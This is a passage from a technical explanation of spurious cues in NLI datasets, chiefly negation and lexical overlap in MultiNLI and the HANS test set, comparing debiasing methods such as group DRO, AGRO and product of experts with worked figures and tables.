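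−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃).

With three equally likely labels, this is 1.585 bits. Knowing the mark reduces it as follows:

| Hypothesis | Share of pairs | Uncertainty left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mark | 7.1% | 1.030 bits | 0.555 bits |
| Without the mark | 92.9% | 1.581 bits | 0.004 bits |

The average reduction is 0.071 × 0.555 + 0.929 × 0.004, or about 0.043 bits. That is less than 3 percent of the uncertainty about the label, while a marked hypothesis removes a third of it.

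The 3 percent and the quarter measure different things. The percentage compares the mark with complete knowledge of the label, which no hypothesis-only classifier has. For a fairer comparison, Fano's inequality limits how little a classifier can know at a given accuracy. With three labels and an error rate e, the uncertainty left after seeing its answer is at most

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e.

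fastText's error rate of 46.1 percent gives 1.457 bits, so its answers carry at least 0.13 bits about the label. The mark carries at most a third as much.

### Ten patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava searched for cues in both the premise and the hypothesis. They list ten patterns, six for contradiction, three for entailment and one for neutral. In the table, coverage is the share of the label's pairs that match the pattern, and precision is the share of matching pairs that have the label.

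| Label | Pattern | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | More than two words in common | 88.5% | 39% |
| Entailment | Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | 38.7% | 54% |
| Entailment | Shared words exceed 40% of all the different words in the pair | 26.2% | 56% |
| Contradiction | One of 21 negation forms in the hypothesis | 31.6% | 53% |
| Contradiction | "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | 6.4% | 73% |
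| Contradiction | "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 4.2% | 72% |
| Contradiction | "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 2.0% | 62% |
| Contradiction | Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | 1.6% | 80% |
| Contradiction | "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 1.0% | 83% |
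| Neutral | Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | 9.1% | 60% |

Only the list of 21 negation forms can be checked without the premise. The other nine patterns depend on both sentences, so neither the negation attribute nor a hypothesis-only classifier can capture them.

The three entailment patterns are versions of lexical overlap, the extent to which two sentences share words. The workers' habit of deleting words from the premise probably contributes to this cue, but overlap, like negation, also has a real connection to the label. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" or "paid" with "liked" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral.

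Overlap can be a more useful shortcut than the negation mark. In every 1,000 pairs of Ravuru and Srivastava's balanced sample, the second pattern in the table would match about 239, and labeling them all as entailment would be right for 129. Of the other 761 pairs, 557 would be neutral or contradictions, so giving all 761 the more common of those two labels would be right for at least 278. Overall accuracy would be at least 40.7 percent, which is 7 points above chance.

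BERT's predictions shifted more when edits removed overlap than they did for any negation pattern. Removing overlap lowered its probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average, and removing the length pattern lowered its probability of neutral by an average of 11 points. No negation pattern had an average shift above 10.1 points. However, an edit that removes overlap must change many words, so the larger shifts may partly reflect larger edits.

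The list of ten patterns includes none of the single words that Gururangan and colleagues found for the other labels, such as "some" for entailment and "because" for neutral. Because each pattern is a line of code, the search also cannot find cues such as topic or style. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, about eight of the ten patterns reappeared.

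### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS in 2019 to test whether models treat overlap as proof of entailment. All the words of each hypothesis occur in its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. The other half carry the label "non-entailment", which combines neutral and contradiction. HANS has three kinds of overlap, illustrated here with invented pairs:

| Kind of overlap | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
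|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the same words in any order | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| Subsequence: an unbroken run of words | The judge near the lawyer laughed. | The lawyer laughed. |
| Constituent: a complete grammatical unit | If the lawyer laughed, the judge left. | The lawyer laughed. |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored 52.4 percent after standard training. It correctly labeled only 10 percent of the non-entailment examples for lexical overlap, 1 percent for subsequences and 5 percent for constituents.

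Joshi and colleagues warn against reading such scores as a measure of how much a model relies on overlap. They compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words were also in the premise:

| Accuracy on non-entailments | HANS | MultiNLI pairs with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

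HANS requires knowledge of passives, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and of adverbs such as "probably". Both are rare in MultiNLI, so a model may fail because it has not learned them. The MultiNLI pairs, in contrast, could make models look better than they are. A worker can write a contradiction by copying the premise and adding "not" or "never", and a model that associates negation words with contradiction could label such a pair correctly without understanding it.

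### Whether training on negation helps elsewhere

*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on the negation and overlap cues in MultiNLI. It used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and measured accuracy on pairs whose label goes against each cue. For overlap, these are pairs where over 90 percent of the hypothesis's words are in the premise but the label is not entailment.

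| Training | All pairs | Pairs against the negation cue | Pairs against the overlap cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO with negation groups | 84.8% | 84.2% | 43.1% |
| AGRO, which finds its own groups | 85.3% | 82.3% | 51.8% |

Group DRO gained 8.4 points on negation, the cue that defined its groups, and lost 2.4 on overlap. The loss may be noise, but the results show no sign that grouping by negation helped with overlap.

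The 45.5 percent is far below the 93.6 percent that Joshi and colleagues found on what seem to be similar pairs. The models and the cut-offs for overlap differ, and the teams may count errors differently. If neutral and contradiction are merged into a single "non-entailment" label, calling a neutral pair a contradiction is not an error. The size of the overlap problem within MultiNLI is therefore as uncertain as the size of the gap between MultiNLI and HANS.

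Training against one cue can help with others. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO with groups defined by gender and hair colour raised accuracy on blond people with glasses from 53.8 to 82.7 percent. Paranjape and colleagues attribute such gains to overlapping groups, since one photograph can have several of the attributes. Giving more weight to photographs of blond men will also give more weight to some photographs of blond people with glasses. On MultiNLI, however, giving more weight to entailments with "never" does little to teach a model about neutral pairs that reuse the premise's words.

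Results on HANS differ somewhat. Ravuru and Srivastava tested several methods on it, including SCER, which uses only the negation mark, and a version of product of experts that uses the nine patterns confirmed for BERT.

Product of experts trains the main model together with a simple model whose only input is which patterns match. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the simple model uses only the negation mark and gives a marked hypothesis a 76 percent chance of being a contradiction and a 10 percent chance of being an entailment. While the main model still gives each label equal probability, the combined loss is 0.27 for a marked contradiction and 2.3 for a marked entailment. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the patterns point to the wrong label. The version in the table also gives more weight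 to rare combinations of a label and a pattern.

| BERT | Information about cues | HANS, all pairs | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 52.4% | 5% |
| JTT | None | 58.2% | 31% |
| SCER | Negation mark | 59.6% | 21% |
| Product of experts with group weights | Nine patterns | 65.0% | 37% |

The last column averages the three kinds of overlap. SCER gained 7.2 points over standard training, so a method given information only about negation improved on a test of overlap. But JTT, which only repeats training with extra weight on errors, gained almost as much overall and got more of the non-entailments right. SCER's improvement may therefore come from its emphasis on badly fitted pairs in general. For RoBERTa, SCER gained only 0.8 points.

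The method that used nine patterns scored 12.6 points higher than standard training, but its algorithm also differed, so the gain does not measure the value of the extra patterns. Its 5.4-point lead over SCER is also uncertain, because each method was trained only three times and the lead has a standard error of about 3 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran ordinary product of experts with different sets of patterns. BERT scored 63.8 percent on HANS with their own patterns and 60.5 percent with the ten words most closely associated with the labels. Single words cannot express overlap, yet they account for 8.1 of the 11.4 points gained over standard training. The comparison is rough because the single-word version was trained only once.

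### Why one cannot simply cross the cues

The obvious way to cover more cues is to define a group for every combination of label and cue values. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of groups as the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. With three labels and k yes-or-no cues, this is 3 × 2ᵏ.

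| Yes-or-no cues | Groups | Average training pairs per group | Average test pairs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34,363 | 20,619 |
| 2 | 12 | 17,181 | 10,309 |
| 5 | 96 | 2,148 | 1,289 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 67 | 40 |

The averages don't show how uneven the groups would be. The rarest of the ten patterns would match about 690 contradictions and 140 other pairs in the split's training set. Those 140 pairs would be divided among 1,024 groups (two labels times the 512 combinations of the other nine patterns), so most of these groups would be empty. Some combinations are also impossible, because a hypothesis with "never", "none" or "no" always matches the longer list of negation forms.

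Worst-group accuracy would also become unreliable. If each of the 3,072 groups had 40 test pairs and a model's true accuracy were 75 percent in every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would be around 50 percent by chance alone.

Checking each cue separately avoids this growth, since ten cues then need only 60 groups, six per cue. But a sample balanced for one cue may be unbalanced for another. Product of experts also avoids the growth, because its simple model can learn a weight for each pattern instead of treating every combination separately.

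### Groups that mix up the cues

If the groups leave out a cue, each group contains both pairs that follow it and pairs that go against it. Zhou and colleagues studied what this does to group DRO. They divided the four negation words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other, and deliberately mixed them in three training groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
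|---|---|---|---|
| No negation word | All labels, 191,341 pairs | – | – |
| "Nobody" or "nothing" | – | 1,406 contradictions | 466 other pairs |
| "No" or "never" | – | 3,065 other pairs | 9,897 contradictions |

Group DRO can change the weight of a whole group but not of individual pairs within it. Let a be the weight of each pair in group 2 and b the weight of each pair in group 3. For "nobody" and "nothing" to give no information about contradiction, contradictions must have half the total weight of the other pairs:

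1,406 × a = 466 × b / 2, so a / b ≈ 0.17.

For "no" and "never", the same condition is

9,897 × b = 3,065 × a / 2, so a / b ≈ 6.5.

Increasing the weight of group 2 counters the cue in "no" and "never" but strengthens the one in "nobody" and "nothing", so no pair of weights counters both cues.

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa and tested it on nine groups, formed by dividing the examples under each label into those with the first set of words, those with the second, and those with neither. Standard training scored 70.8 percent on the worst group. Group DRO scored 77.9 percent when it trained on the same nine groups, but only 69.7 percent when it trained on the three mixed groups, so badly chosen groups eliminated its advantage over standard training.

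The paper's own method, group-conditional DRO, also changes weights within groups. It gives more weight to the pairs with the highest losses, and it emphasizes a smaller share of the pairs in larger groups. With the paper's settings, that share is about 2 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in each of the others. The method scored 75.3 percent with the mixed groups, recovering most of the drop in score. The smallest of the nine groups probably has only about 130 test pairs, so small differences in these scores mean little.

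Zhou and colleagues deliberately made their groups conflict. The negation split's groups were not designed this way, but they mix pairs with high and low word overlap. Giving more weight to entailments with negation also gives more weight to pairs of nearly identical sentences, for which relying on overlap gives the right answer.

### Searching for the groups

Paranjape and colleagues' method, AGRO, requires no list of cues. It trains a second network, the grouper, to divide the training pairs into groups on which the main model does badly. If θ are the main model's parameters and φ the grouper's, the objective is roughly

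minimum over θ of maximum over φ of [ the loss of the worst group ].

The grouper receives each pair's label, its representation before and after training on the task, and a model's predictions for it. That model must not have trained on the pair, because a large model makes almost no errors on its own training pairs. The grouper gives each pair a probability of belonging to each group, so a pair can belong partly to several. It starts from clusters of similar errors because it tends to put every pair in one group when it starts at random.

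The AGRO researchers used nine groups for MultiNLI. AGRO came within 2 points of group DRO on the negation cue and was 6.3 points better than standard training on the overlap cue. They describe the method as needing no group labels, even for choosing settings, but they report in the appendix that they tuned one setting using accuracy on the known worst group. Some information about negation may therefore have influenced the result.

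Annotators looked for what the examples in a group had in common. They saw four examples from the group and chose which of two others belonged with them. They were right 70 percent of the time across groups from MultiNLI and two other datasets. They then edited the chosen example to try to change the model's answer. In one MultiNLI group, neutral hypotheses contained words such as "all", "only" and "solely". In another, contradictions relied on opposites. For example, the premise "Stand behind it" contradicts a hypothesis about standing so that it is in front of you. The negation attribute covers neither pattern.

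AGRO's gains on other datasets were modest. Paranjape and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 3.0 percent over standard training across seven test sets. This equals 1.2 percentage points, and more than half of the total gain comes from one test set. On HANS, AGRO scored 73.1 percent and standard training scored 74.6 percent, even though AGRO did better on MultiNLI's own overlap pairs. This fits the warning that HANS and the overlap pairs measure different things.

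A search for errors may find pairs that are hard or mislabelled rather than pairs that share a misleading cue. GEORGE, an earlier method that groups examples by representation and loss, reduced accuracy on all MultiNLI pairs to 58.4 percent. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to groups with wrong labels. A person still has to check whether the groups reveal a shortcut. The groups also depend on the model, so they can't replace a fixed benchmark.

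### The limits of balancing

Another approach is to remove the cues from the data. However, Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a cue for the other labels. Removing all contradictions with negation words from the split's training set would make those words rarer and reduce the information they carry about the label to about 0.009 bits on average. But the words would then rule out contradiction completely, whereas in the original data they only make it more likely.

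They would rather balance a cue across labels than eliminate it. Deleting the easy pairs would also remove real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". For future datasets, they suggest changing the instructions to workers or using a program to flag overused tricks while the workers are still writing.

Balancing one cue can unbalance another, which is one of the objections that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Schwartz and Stanovsky. Suppose a dataset has two labels, and "never" occurs in 60 contradictions and 20 entailments. Deleting 40 of those contradictions at random balances the word:

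| Pairs | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, with "never" | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Low overlap, with "never" | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| High overlap, without "never" | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| All with "never" | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| All with high overlap | 60 | 40 | 60 |

High overlap was uninformative before the deletion and now predicts entailment 60 percent of the time. This could happen in MultiNLI because a worker who negates the premise often keeps most of its words. Such contradictions are counterexamples to the overlap cue, and balancing negation removes many of them. Group DRO may have a similar effect by giving these contradictions less weight than the rare groups. That could explain its small loss on the overlap pairs, but Paranjape and colleagues did not test this.

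Balancing every word at once would avoid this problem for single words, but not for overlap or for combinations of words. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs, 1,900 times the number of examples in the split's training set. One reply is that Gardner and colleagues require only single words to be uninformative, which leaves combinations of words for a model to learn from.

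Joshi and colleagues agree that balancing has limits but find that it generally helps, because it gives a model more practice with rare combinations. To test the limits, they trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label. The model did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, although overlap had never predicted the label in its training data. They suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap entailments require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowledge of geography.

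For such cases, they see promise in large language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, since these models do not need to train on a biased dataset. But a model's pretraining text may already include MultiNLI or similar data, so the model may still have learned the cues.
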